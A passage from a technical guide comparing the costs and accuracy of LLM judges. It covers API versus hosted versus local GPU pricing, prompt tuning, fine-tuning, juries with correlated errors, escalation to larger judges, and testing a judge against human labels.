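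Prices also change faster than hardware wears out. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by roughly 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20, amid pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models (Axios, *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices*, 2026). Less than two months later, it released GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 (Franzen, *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, 2026). The cost of the example's 1,000 judgments on Luna thus fell from about $3.30 to $0.66 and then to $0.30, which raised the break-even utilisation of a $2 GPU from 8% to 42% and then to 93%. Anyone who bought a GPU in July, just before the first cut, to avoid Luna's fees would have lost nearly all the expected saving by the end of September.

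Old models don't get cheaper in the same way. OpenAI's *Pricing* page still lists the 2023 version of GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. At those rates, 1,000 judgments like the one in the example would cost $63, compared with $24 for GPT-4 Turbo. Some benchmarks specify these models as judges, and *SP^2DPO* (2026), a study of preference training, used both because it followed the benchmarks' official settings. Keeping scores comparable with published ones can therefore cost several times as much as using a newer and probably better judge.

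A cost estimate can also easily use the price for the wrong version of a model. *Case-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation for Enterprise-Scale RAG Systems* (2026) estimated that judging 469 conversation turns with GPT-4.1 would cost about $6.60, at 3,000 input and 400 output tokens per turn. Its prices of $3 and $12 per million input and output tokens match OpenAI's rates for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1. The ordinary model costs $2 and $8, which lowers the estimate to about $4.30.

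### Hosted open-weight models

A hosting company runs an open-weight model and charges by the token, so the customer doesn't pay for idle time. The host can keep each GPU busy by sharing it among many customers, which is why, in the table above, hosted Qwen3-32B costs only a little more than a fully used GPU.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) collected 211,386 judgments from three Qwen models on Bedrock for an estimated $288, or $1.36 per 1,000 judgments. The prompts averaged about 7,600 tokens and the answers 59, so input made up 96% of the cost.

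With the same token counts, GPT-6.2 Sol would have cost about $3,300 and Luna about $170. Hosting Qwen3-32B, the smallest of the three, cost $81. An H100 doing 500 trillion operations a second would have needed at least 19 hours to process those prompts, or at least $38 at $2 an hour. A team renting its own GPU would therefore have saved at most $43, and only if it kept the GPU busy at least about half the time.

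Hosted models were also among the best value in Norman and colleagues' test of 21 judges. The table lists four of these judges with their JudgeBench kappa and the study's input prices from April 2026. For each of the other 17 judges, at least one of these four scored higher and cost no more.

| Judge | Weights | Input price per million | JudgeBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B | open, hosted | $0.15 | 0.687 |
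| Kimi K2.5 | open, hosted | $0.60 | 0.720 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | proprietary | $2.00 | 0.841 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | proprietary | $5.00 | 0.875 |

GPT-5.4 cost about 17 times as much per input token as GPT-oss 120B and scored lower. Claude Opus 4.6 makes the list only if kappa is the measure, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had slightly higher percent agreement. On MT-Bench preferences, DeepSeek V3.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 at a ninth of the input price.

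Norman and colleagues left out output prices because their judges wrote short verdicts. That probably makes GPT-oss 120B look cheaper than it is, because it normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. Even so, a model's hosted price has little to do with its total size. Qwen 3 8B cost $0.20, more than GPT-oss 120B, a far larger mixture-of-experts model.

### Accuracy and cost of 17 video judges

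Few studies report both the cost and the accuracy of each judge. *PLAYLISTEVAL* (Islam and Song, 2026) reports both for 17 judges, seven accessed through APIs and ten run on the researchers' own H200 GPUs. Each judge compared two answers to a question about a video collection roughly 100 hours long. It received 128 frames, with the matching audio or transcript, and had to choose the answer with fewer or milder errors. A language model had written the answers and planted the errors. In a sample of 152 pairs, 93% of human ratings favoured the answer intended to be better.

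Running all 17 judges once over 630 pairs cost $340 in total, including $95 for GPU time at $4 an hour. The table shows which judges were both less accurate and more expensive than another judge.

| Judge | Run on | Accuracy | Cost | Beaten on both by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | API | 75.4% | $21.44 | none |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | API | 73.9% | $33.92 | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | API | 72.5% | $25.79 | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
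| Kimi-K2.6 | API | 71.4% | $68.60 | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | API | 70.2% | $82.21 | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
| Qwen-3.7-Flash | API | 67.5% | $4.32 | none |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | own GPU | 59.7% | $15.50 | Qwen-3.7-Flash |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite | API | 59.5% | $9.11 | Qwen-3.7-Flash |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | own GPU | 56.7% | $24.61 | Qwen-3.7-Flash |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | own GPU | 56.2% | $19.56 | Qwen-3.7-Flash |
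| InternLM-2.5-Reward | own GPU | 52.7% | $2.55 | none |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | own GPU | 51.6% | $10.51 | Qwen-3.7-Flash |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B | own GPU | 48.9% | $4.83 | Qwen-3.7-Flash |
| VideoJudge-3B | own GPU | 48.3% | $0.97 | none |
| VideoJudge-7B | own GPU | 47.8% | $10.92 | Qwen-3.7-Flash |
| Gemma-4-E2B | own GPU | 46.0% | $3.61 | InternLM-2.5-Reward |
| Gemma-4-E4B | own GPU | 44.3% | $1.69 | VideoJudge-3B |

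Thirteen of the 17 judges were both more expensive and less accurate than some other judge. Of the remaining four, InternLM-2.5-Reward and VideoJudge-3B were cheap but no better than guessing, so Qwen-3.7-Flash and Gemini-3.7-Flash are the only sensible choices. Qwen-3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Terra may be as accurate as Gemini-3.7-Flash, because the margin of error with 630 pairs is more than 3 points either way, but they cost more.

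Judging the same number of pairs costs less than a fifth as much with the local Gemma-4-26B-A4B as with Gemini-3.1-Pro. But Gemma is right 59.7% of the time, compared with 70.2% for Gemini, so it needs about 4.3 times as many pairs to detect the same difference between two systems. That raises Gemma's cost to $67, against $82 for Gemini. Qwen-3.7-Flash would cost about $6. These figures assume random errors, but Gemma's were partly systematic, since it picked the first answer about 70% of the time.

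Gemma looks worse when each pair is judged in both orders. It chose the right answer both times for only 35% of pairs, compared with 65% for Gemini-3.7-Flash. The two passes would therefore cost 14 cents per pair judged correctly in both orders with Gemma, and 10 cents with Gemini-3.7-Flash.

Cheaper GPUs would not have made the local judges competitive. Gemma took 3.9 GPU-hours, so it would match the cost of Qwen-3.7-Flash only if an H200 rented for about $1.10 an hour, and Qwen-3.7-Flash would still be 8 points more accurate. Islam and Song counted only the time the GPUs were in use, so any paid idle time would add to the local cost.

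The result doesn't apply directly to text. Video prompts contain tens of thousands of tokens, and the local models were mostly small. None was a dense model of about 30 billion parameters, the size that does well on text. Gemma's time of about 22 seconds per pair might also have been shorter on a better-tuned server.

### What the list prices leave out

Reasoning can cost more than everything else in a judgment. If the judge in the first example writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per judgment, the cost of 1,000 judgments rises from $6 to $16. TrustList notes that the API for GPT-6.2 Sol does not accept a reasoning setting of "none", so the model always does some reasoning and $6 is probably too low for it.

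Reasoning adds proportionally less to the bill when the prompt is very long. In the video test, raising Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite from minimal to medium reasoning quadrupled its output, but the bill rose only from $8.26 to $9.11, and accuracy rose by 7.8 points. The high setting cost another $0.39 and added 0.2 points. With prompts of 84,000 tokens, shortening the input saved more than reducing reasoning. Playing the audio at double speed cut the bill by 25%, and accuracy rose slightly.

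Prices per token are also hard to compare, because models divide the same material into different numbers of tokens. Islam and Song gave Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.6-Terra the same frames and transcripts, but Kimi used 46.2 million tokens and Terra 23.5 million. Running 50 real items through each judge and comparing the bills is more reliable than estimating costs from list prices.

The easiest way to save on API fees is to accept a delay, since an evaluation seldom needs its verdicts at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists batch processing at half the standard price. For GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI also offers a 30% discount if it can take up to two hours to finish the work, and 40% if it can take up to eight. Some requirements raise the price, such as processing data in a chosen region, for which OpenAI adds 10%.

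Prefix caching lowers API bills too. Reading a 20,000-token transcript ten times, once for each criterion, costs $0.40 at Sol's price of $2 per million tokens. With caching, the first call stores the transcript at $2.50 per million and the other nine read it at $0.10 per million, for a total of about $0.07.

Other costs multiply. *SP^2DPO* includes the number of calls per item and a multiplier for retries in its cost formula:

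total cost = items × calls per item × retry multiplier × cost per call

Judging 1,000 pairs once costs $6. Judging each pair three times in each order, and repeating 5% of calls after errors, multiplies the cost by 6.3, to $38.

Some APIs make repeated verdicts cheaper by returning several outputs for one prompt and charging for the input only once, as *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes. Five verdicts per item would then cost $18 per 1,000 items in the first example instead of $30. For a judge that writes only a five-token verdict, they would cost $3.25 instead of $15.25. Reversing the order of the answers being judged still requires a second prompt.

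A small trial can also show whether judges need to be run more than once. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate computers, found that three runs of its judges differed by at most 0.6% on average, so it used a single run of each judge.

Judging only a sample saves money as well as time. Schmidt and colleagues estimated that their 27B judge would have cost $361 at API rates for 97 search queries, or $3.72 per query. Making only 35% of the judgments lowered the estimate to $1.33 per query and kept the ranking of 18 search systems nearly the same (a Kendall's tau of 0.969). The judge graded each query's pool of documents once, and the researchers can reuse those grades at no further cost to score any new system that reorders the same documents. Pairwise verdicts on chatbot answers are less reusable because each new system writes new answers.

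### Idle time, purchase and power

Many published costs for local judges count only the time the GPU was working. *Our Own Jev* gives $0.62 per 1,000 sessions for its own 27B judge and $6.30 for a frontier model, but the local judge would cost more if its GPU were busy less than about 10% of the time.

Utilisation is often that low when an evaluation runs only occasionally. At two judgments a second, 10,000 judgments take 1.4 hours. A team that runs them once a week on a GPU rented around the clock uses it 0.8% of the time and pays $336 a week, compared with $60 for GPT-6.2 Sol, or $30 if the requests are sent as a batch. Renting the GPU for only two hours a week, including time to load the model, would cost $4, but a script would need to start the machine and shut it down afterwards.

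Buying a GPU makes sense only if it will be in use most of the time. Suppose a data-centre GPU and its share of a server cost $30,000, last three years and use $0.15 of electricity per hour. If renting costs $2 per hour, then even ignoring repairs and staff time, buying becomes cheaper only after 30,000 / (2 − 0.15), or about 16,200 hours of use. That is 62% of the hours in three years.

Buying a desktop card puts less money at risk. Suppose a 24 GB card costs $2,000 and runs a 27B judge at 4 bits, making one judgment every three seconds, while the whole computer uses $0.075 of electricity per hour. Electricity then costs about 6 cents per 1,000 judgments. If the card replaces GPT-6.2 Sol at $6 per 1,000 judgments, it pays for itself after about 340,000 judgments, or 12 days of continuous work. If it replaces Luna, it pays for itself after 8.4 million judgments, or nearly ten months of continuous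 work. Someone who already owns a suitable card for other work pays only for the electricity, which makes local judging cheaper than any API in the table.

### The cheapest choice by volume and repetition

The table below gives monthly costs for judgments of 1,500 input and 300 output tokens each. The GPU costs $2 an hour and processes two judgments a second. The hourly column leaves out start-up time, and none of the columns includes staff costs.

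| Judgments per month | GPT-6.2 Sol, batch | Hosted Qwen3-32B | GPT-6 Luna | GPU by the hour | GPU all month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $30 | $4 | $3 | $3 | $1,440 |
| 100,000 | $300 | $41 | $30 | $28 | $1,440 |
| 1 million | $3,000 | $405 | $300 | $278 | $1,440 |
| 5 million | $15,000 | $2,025 | $1,500 | $1,389 | $1,440 |

For a single evaluation of up to a few tens of thousands of judgments, an API is cheapest because the fees are lower than the cost of setting up a GPU. Even with Sol, 10,000 batched judgments cost only $30, less than an hour of most engineers' time. At this scale, accuracy is a better reason to choose a judge than price, and collecting human labels will probably cost more than either the API fees or the GPU setup.

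Repeated evaluation justifies setting up a local judge mainly when the alternative is an expensive model. Suppose a local 27B judge agrees with people as well as Sol does on the task. At 100,000 judgments a month, it saves about $270 a month over Sol's batch price, so two days of set-up at $600 a day pay for themselves in four to five months. If Luna or a hosted Qwen model is also accurate enough, the local judge saves only $2 to $13 a month, and the set-up takes more than seven years to pay for itself.

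Hosted open-weight models are the cheapest choice when the evaluation needs a particular open model and the volume is too small or too irregular to keep a GPU busy. An evaluation may need a particular model because it judges the task best or because the scores have to stay comparable for years. Hosting also suits models that are too large to run locally. Kimi-K3, for example, needs 18 or more GPUs, so for an afternoon of judging, paying a host that charges by the token makes more sense than renting the hardware.

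Renting a GPU all month makes sense when a team needs millions of judgments, for example to check every response a product gives. Live traffic usually falls at night, so a GPU fast enough for the busiest hour may be idle for much of the day. If the verdicts can wait, the team can queue the responses and judge them at a steady rate with fewer GPUs.

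## Making a small judge good enough

A small judge costs less to run than a large one but makes more mistakes. On the *JudgeProfile* test pairs, Qwen3.5-4B matched 63.8% of the labels and Qwen3.5-27B matched 70.8%. The 4B model does about a seventh of the arithmetic. Several methods can narrow the accuracy gap. Improving the prompt takes a few hours, training usually takes hundreds or thousands of labels, and running several judges or passing hard items to a larger one adds to the cost of every evaluation.

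### Searching for a better prompt and settings

Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, compared 4,480 judge configurations, combining 80 prompts with seven open-weight models, four temperatures, and one or both presentation orders. The prompts differed in how the judge gave its verdict, whether it first wrote an explanation or its own answer, and whether it saw an example.

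Running every configuration on all 3,548 human votes in the validation set would have taken 15.9 million judgments. Instead, the search ran every configuration on 400 votes, then the best 1,200 configurations on 1,200 votes and the best 400 on the full set. This took 4.7 million judgments, or 29% as many. A configuration ranked highly if no other was both cheaper and more accurate, so the search kept good cheap judges as well as good expensive ones.

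The estimated cost of the search was about $2,000, compared with $2 million for the usual method. Dropping weak candidates early reduced the cost only about threefold. Most of the saving came from comparing each judge's verdicts directly with people's votes, instead of having every candidate judge rank a whole set of models, as the usual method does.

The table shows how often the best judge in each size class agreed with people on two test sets. The LMSys votes come from Chatbot Arena and include ties, so random guessing scores 33%. PandaLM-7B and JudgeLM-7B are older models fine-tuned to act as judges.

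| Judge | LMSys votes | PandaLM test set |
|---|---|---|
| Always choose the longer answer | 42% | 60% |
| PandaLM-7B | 38% | 62% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 42% | |
| GPT-4o mini with the Arena-Hard prompt | 50% | |
| Best found below 10B | 45% | 67% |
| Best found below 32B | 47% | 78% |
| Best found below 72B | 49% | 76% |

The judge below 10B cost $0.21 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-4o mini $1.20. But the search over 4,480 options seems to have added little accuracy on the LMSys votes, because its winner did about as well as a sensible default prompt. In a separate test on a random sample of those votes, Salinas and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models one default prompt. The models agreed with people 45% of the time at 7B, 48% at 32B and 50% at 72B. The comparison with the search winner is rough because the samples differ.

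The search is more useful for showing which settings to avoid. The output format mattered almost as much as the choice of model, especially for small judges. Asking for a score from 0 to 10 for each of the two answers worked best. Higher temperatures lowered agreement, and so did asking for an explanation or for the judge's own answer. Averaging over both presentation orders raised agreement. An example in the prompt helped large judges but confused small ones, and in general large and small models did best with different prompts. A team that tunes its prompt on a 70B judge should therefore tune it again before switching to an 8B judge.

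None of those models was built to reason at length before answering. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* tested ten newer reasoning models, which checked answers to 600 very hard questions against reference answers. Replacing the shortest prompt with the longest hardly changed accuracy but made the judges stricter. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 81% of their errors with the short prompt and 52% with the long one. Editing the prompt halfway through a project may therefore lower scores even though the judge is no more accurate.

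Lowering reasoning effort did not measurably change accuracy, even on the 47 most disputed items, where switching models changed it by 13 points on average. Lower effort is therefore a useful saving, but probably only when the judge has a reference answer. Without one, more effort raised o3-mini's accuracy on JudgeBench reasoning pairs from 69% to 90%. The average accuracy of 96.5% is also inflated, because the judges' own consensus was used as the correct label for 553 of the 600 items.

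For ratings, the scale can matter more than the prompt. Judges that rated the toxicity of sentences from −3 to 3 gave scores that were 0.31 points too high on average, after conversion to a seven-point scale. They probably treated zero as "neutral" rather than as just the midpoint. For toxicity ratings, changing the scale shifted the average score more than changing the model did (0.19 points against 0.15), although the paper concludes that the choice of model is the main source of variation.

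A team with one model can run a much smaller search. It could try 80 prompts on 100 labelled items, the best 27 on 300 items and the best nine on 900. That takes about 24,000 judgments, or less than four hours at two judgments a second. The winning prompt's score will be somewhat too high because the search also selects for luck, so the team needs fresh labels to measure how good the prompt is.

### Training the judge on labels

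Cao and colleagues tried several ways of adapting judges to the labels in *JudgeProfile*. One was LoRA fine-tuning, which leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Another, reweighting, leaves the whole model alone. The judge says which response has more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail or factual accuracy, and a simple formula combines its answers:

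P(A is better) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here dᵢ records which response has more of attribute i, and wᵢ is that attribute's weight. The function σ turns the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Training sets only the weights and the constant b, separately for each dataset. In rubric prompting, the third method, the prompt lists the six attributes with the largest weights and the judge balances them itself.

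The table shows accuracy on the 11,765 test pairs. "All" means all 35,156 training labels, an average of about 2,070 for each of the 17 datasets.

| Method | Labels per dataset | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama 4 Scout (109B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 0 | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Reweighting | 32 | 66.0% | 67.2% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| Reweighting | 256 | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 70.2% |
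| Fine-tuning | 256 | 65.7% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 64.8% |
| Rubric prompting, 6 attributes | all | 66.8% | 68.1% | 73.3% | 68.1% |
| Reweighting, 6 attributes | all | 68.6% | 70.9% | 73.3% | 70.7% |
| Reweighting | all | 69.5% | 71.6% | 74.3% | 72.0% |
| Fine-tuning | all | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.7% | 68.5% |

With all the labels, fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-4B by 9 points, to the level of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi-K3 without fine-tuning (72.7%). It also narrowed the gap between the 4B and 27B models from 7 points to less than 3. With 256 labels per dataset, fine-tuning barely helped, while reweighting, which has far less to learn, added 2 to 4 points. Cao and colleagues suggest that a few hundred labels provide little information for fine-tuning because each label shows which response won but not why.

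Reweighting needs more calls because the judge compares each pair on every attribute in both orders. That takes 174 calls per pair with the full set of attributes, or 12 with six. If the attribute comes last in the prompt, prefix caching lets the server process each pair only twice, once per order, and each extra attribute then adds very little computation. Without caching, 12 calls to the 4B judge take more computation than one call to the 27B judge, which is more accurate even without training.

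### What the trained judges learned

The comparison with Kimi-K3 makes the small judge look better than it is. Cao and colleagues split every dataset into training and test pairs, so the small judge was trained on thousands of examples of which responses each dataset labels as better, while Kimi-K3 was given none. Some patterns in those labels have little to do with quality. In the pairs from RM-Bench, the correct response is always the plainer one, and the longer response wins less than 4% of the time. Reweighting raised the average judge's accuracy there from 65% to 94%, largely by training it to choose the plainer text.

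Ties explain another part of the gain. After reweighting with all the labels, Qwen3.5-4B judged about 670 more test pairs correctly, on net. About 440 of these came from two datasets, the summaries and the MT-Bench votes. The untrained judge had scored 33.7% and 54.8% on them, probably because its ties counted as errors. The formula nearly always picks a winner, and on the summaries even random guessing would have added 16 points. It is therefore worth removing the tie option (if the task has no ties) and checking that the program can read every verdict before collecting any training labels.

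Reweighting also made judges worse at recognising correct answers. On JudgeBench, Qwen3.5-4B fell from 81.2% to 66.2%, the 27B model from 88.3% to 79.2% and Kimi-K3 from 93.5% to 80.5%. There are only 154 test pairs, but the drops are large. A weighted sum of qualities such as clarity and depth is a reasonable model of taste, but a single mistake can make a clear and detailed derivation wrong, so reweighting is a poor choice for mathematics or code.

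Fine-tuned judges look less promising on new tasks. PandaLM-7B agreed with the LMSys votes less often than a rule that always picks the longer answer, and JudgeLM-7B only matched that rule. Salinas and colleagues attribute this to instructions that were longer and more complex than those in the training data. Even on PandaLM's own test set, a 70B version of PandaLM scored 67%, the same as the best judge below 10B that had not been trained to judge. These fine-tuned models are old, and a newer one might generalise better.

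Training a small judge on a wider range of tasks may help. *Our Own Jev*, a paper from PayPal, describes a 2B model trained on about 25,000 varied decisions. The model scored 86% on a type of problem left out of training, 90% on a new topic and 89% in a new language, but the test items came from the same collection as the training data. On 111 hard items from a separate benchmark, it scored 61%, the same as a 4B model with no such training.

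The case for fine-tuning is strongest when the judge has one stable task and there are expert labels for it. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Claude Haiku, a small proprietary model, to check answers about contracts. The judge splits an answer into points, marks each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and then adds any missing points. Its agreement with lawyers' marks rose from 0.447 to 0.821, compared with 0.757 for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet without fine-tuning. The two Haiku scores come from different prompts, but the prompt made little difference after fine-tuning, since another one gave 0.812.

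The test used the same nine kinds of contract as the training data, which suits a company that reviews those contracts. But lawyers had marked only 24 of the 2,144 points as incorrect. Missing all 24 could lower a judge's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so the overall score is a poor measure of how well it catches the mistakes a lawyer would care about most. Anyone fine-tuning a judge should measure its accuracy on rare, serious errors separately.

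### Reading the verdict in one pass

A program can end the prompt where the answer letter would go and compare the token probabilities of A and B, so the judge doesn't have to write anything. This takes one forward pass (one run of the text through the model), avoids malformed verdicts, and gives a measure of confidence.

PayPal used a variant of this method to sort about 148,000 records of coding sessions. *Our Own Jev* describes how the developers added a small component to a 4B and a 27B model to score each allowed answer. They trained only this component and a LoRA adapter, together less than 1% of either model's size. The judge classifies each session by whether it is coding work, whether it belongs to the company's own engineering field, and which of eight kinds of work it is. Training the 4B version took 42 minutes on one GPU.

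PayPal's 4B judge takes about three minutes of GPU time for 1,000 sessions and costs about $0.06, compared with $6.30 for the frontier model it replaced. The frontier model cost more partly because it worked as an agent on batches of sessions and wrote out its reasoning. Neither judge read the full transcripts, because a script reduced each session to a short summary with the first 200 characters of the request and counts of tools, errors and file types. If the summary and questions came to 1,000 tokens per session, GPT-6 Luna could read the input for 1,000 sessions for about $0.10. That is only about $0.04 more than the 4B judge, so the best argument for using it is that the sessions contain source code that cannot leave the company.

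The table shows how often the judges gave the same answers as a frontier model on 200 sessions.

| Question | Simple rules, no model | 4B judge | 27B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it coding work? | 73.5% | 85.0% | 83.0% |
| Is it in the company's field? | 56.0% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Which of eight kinds of work? | 24.0% | 68.0% | 69.5% |

These figures measure agreement with another LLM judge, so they don't show how often people would agree. The frontier model gave a different answer to one of the first two questions on 8.5% of the sessions it labelled twice, which limits how closely any judge could match it. Of the 200 sessions, 56 overlapped with the training data, and agreement was 1.5 to 3.8 points lower on the rest. On the third question, the 4B judge recognised only two of the 18 sessions that added a new feature, a serious weakness that the average doesn't show.

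A judge trained this way may be unable to answer a new kind of question. Before the developers trained the 27B judge on the eight kinds of work, it chose the right one 14% of the time, barely more than the 12.5% expected from guessing. Its scoring component had learned only the two yes-or-no questions. Reading the probabilities of ordinary answer letters avoids this problem, because the model can already answer with them.

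One-pass judges also cannot reason before answering. On the 111 hard benchmark items, the best of PayPal's own one-pass models scored 79%, while GPT-5.6 Luna and a DeepSeek Flash model, which write out their answers, both scored 96%. One-pass judging is much better suited to sorting and routing, where the answer is mostly visible in the text, than to checking a derivation.

### Juries and correlated errors

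A jury combines the verdicts of several judges, or of several runs of one judge. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) argued for using several smaller models from different families instead of one large model such as GPT-4. Across six datasets, their panel did better than a single large judge, showed less bias towards its members' own model families and cost less than a seventh as much.

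Voting helps only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. The correlation between their errors is 0 if one judge's mistake tells us nothing about the others', and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. Yang and colleagues used a formula (the beta-binomial distribution) that predicts a jury's accuracy from this correlation and the accuracy of one vote. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, it gives these results with five votes:

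| Error correlation | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 83.7% |
| 0.2 | 76.5% |
| 0.44 | 72.5% |
| 0.7 | 70.6% |
| 0.95 | 70.0% |

When Yang and colleagues ran the same judge repeatedly on LLMBar, the correlation between runs was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. At those levels, four extra votes barely help. Sampling the judge again removes only the random part of its errors, and a model that misinterprets a question usually does so every time. The formula's typical error on LLMBar was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 points when assuming independent votes.

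The main example is less clear than these correlations. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. This judge was wrong more than half the time, so five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to 43.1%. Correlated errors therefore don't explain why the gain was small. The rise is about eight pairs out of 419 and may be chance.

Using different models reduces the correlation but doesn't remove it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine leading models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human labels per item. Together, the models provided about as much information as two independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.44 under the usual formula for correlated votes. The best single judge matched or beat the full panel in every condition, and more sophisticated ways of combining the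 votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation.

This is consistent with the result from Verga and colleagues, who compared their panel with one particular large judge. Kohli compared a panel with its best member, which can only be identified with human labels. A team with labels can usually pick the best judge and run it alone. Without labels, a jury at least reduces the risk of relying on the worst judge.

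A jury of small judges may also be less accurate than a single larger judge. Suppose five different 4B models each score 63.8%, like Qwen3.5-4B, and their errors have a correlation of 0.44. The formula gives their majority vote an accuracy of 65.7%. A single Qwen3.5-27B scored 70.8% and needs only about a third more compute than the five together. The correlation for small models on this task could be lower, but it would have to be close to zero for the jury to be clearly more accurate.

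Averaging works better for ratings when some judges rate too high and others too low. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, each model tended to err in one direction, and averaging the ratings of three different models reduced the deviation from people's average ratings by 35% to 37%. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the judges share, such as the tendency to pass wrong answers.

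More elaborate systems choose the jury separately for each item. Li and colleagues, in *Who Judges the Judge?*, trained a separate model for each of ten judges to predict from features of the text, such as its length and topic, whether that judge would agree with people. The system averages the grades of the judges it predicts will be most reliable, weighted by their predicted reliability. It agreed with people better than any single judge or fixed jury, and worked best with about five to eight judges. Running that many judges is expensive, and training the predictors requires human labels.

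A jury can also combine its votes using a rule that suits the task. Enguehard and colleagues combined three fine-tuned judges, marking a point as incorrect if any of them did and otherwise following the majority. Agreement with the lawyers reached 0.852, compared with 0.821 for the single judge described above and 0.836 for another fine-tuned version. The rule catches more errors but raises more false alarms, so it makes sense when missing an error is worse than having to check a point again.

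Another way to combine judges is to have them debate, but the weaker judge may just defer to the stronger one. In Yang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-4B reached 89.7% on LLMBar after up to three rounds of debate with GLM-5.1, which scored 90.0% alone. A team that can afford to run GLM-5.1 in a debate on every item could use it as the judge instead.

### Passing uncertain cases to a larger judge

Most items in an evaluation may be easy enough for a small judge. With escalation, the small judge decides the items it is confident about and passes the rest to a larger one. The subtitle of *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) puts the rule briefly: "Accept When Confident, Escalate When Unsure". The expected cost is

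cost per item = cost of small judge + share passed on × cost of large judge

This is cheaper than using the large judge for everything only if the small judge costs less than the share of items it decides multiplied by the large judge's cost. The expected error rate is

error rate = share decided × small judge's error rate on those items + share passed on × large judge's error rate on the rest

The large judge's error rate on the items it receives will usually be higher than its average, because they are the difficult ones.

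A small judge can decide the items it is confident about and pass the rest to a larger judge. *Our Own Jev* didn't pair its small judge with a larger one, but it reports results for a one-pass model with 35 billion parameters on 7,371 items. The model was at least 90% confident on 42.3% of them and wrong on 1.9% of those. If such a judge costs $0.28 per 1,000 items and passes the other 57.7% to GPT-6.2 Sol at $6 per 1,000, the total is $3.74 per 1,000, which is 38% less than sending everything to Sol. The small judge would contribute about eight errors per 1,000 items. If the larger judge were GPT-6 Luna at $0.30 per 1,000, the total would be $0.45, more than sending everything to Luna.

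A weaker judge saves less and makes more errors. On test sets from outside the project, the 2B version gave confident verdicts on only 19.1% of items, and 7.7% of those verdicts were wrong. Even if it cost nothing to run, it would save only 19% of the fees and contribute 15 errors per 1,000 items. Its error rate on the full set was only 4.2%, probably because nearly a third of those items resembled its training data. The 35B model's 1.9% error rate may be too low for the same reason, so the confidence threshold should come from labelled examples of the actual task.

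A team can detect a judge's uncertainty even without token probabilities. If it already runs the judge on each pair in both orders, it can send the pairs where the verdict changes to a larger judge. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 25% of JudgeBench pairs, so a larger judge would have had to evaluate only those.

A person can also take the place of the larger judge. Enguehard and colleagues used an LLM judge to grade answers about contracts, and sent lawyers only the answers that got less than full marks for correctness or low marks for relevance. They estimate that this saved up to 50% of the lawyers' time on the company's own contracts and up to 30% on a public set. Because the method sorts answers by grade rather than by the judge's confidence, lawyers never see a wrong answer that got high grades on both.

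Sorting by confidence has a similar weakness. A small judge may be as confident in an outdated fact as in a correct one, and then it won't escalate the item. Escalation therefore works best when the small judge's errors are mostly close calls. Questions that depend on recent or obscure facts should go straight to the larger judge or come with a reference answer.

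## Testing the chosen judge and correcting for its errors

Published results can narrow the choice to two or three judges, but agreement with people varies so much between tasks that only a test on one's own material shows how well a judge does there. The human labels from that test also show which way the judge errs, so the evaluator can use them to correct the judge's scores.

### A test on the real task

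The test items should be a random sample of what the judge will grade, including responses from every system under comparison. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises keeping these items separate from those used to develop the prompt. Rewording the prompt after looking at even a few disagreements makes the result too favourable, because the new prompt fits those items.

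At least three people should label each item independently, without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which system wrote the response. Their majority label is the standard for the judge, and their agreement with each other shows how clear the task is. If the task is pairwise, the judge should see every pair in both orders. Verdicts that change with the order should be handled by a rule chosen in advance, such as counting them as ties. Sending the same prompt twice doesn't test for position bias, since a judge can give repeatable verdicts and still have a strong position bias, as Qwen 3 8B does.

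The results should include the raw counts, kappa with an interval, the agreement among people and the number of unreadable verdicts. They should also give agreement for each type of item, because a good average can hide a type on which the judge fails.

The judge needs a new test after any change to its model, prompt or precision. Retesting takes little work because the new judge can grade the same labeled items.

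### What 100 and 500 labels can show

An approximate 95% interval for kappa is

κ ± 1.96 × √(pₒ × (1 − pₒ) / n) / (1 − pₑ)

where n is the number of labelled items. The table shows the intervals that smaller samples with the same proportions as the 1,000-answer example from the first section would give.

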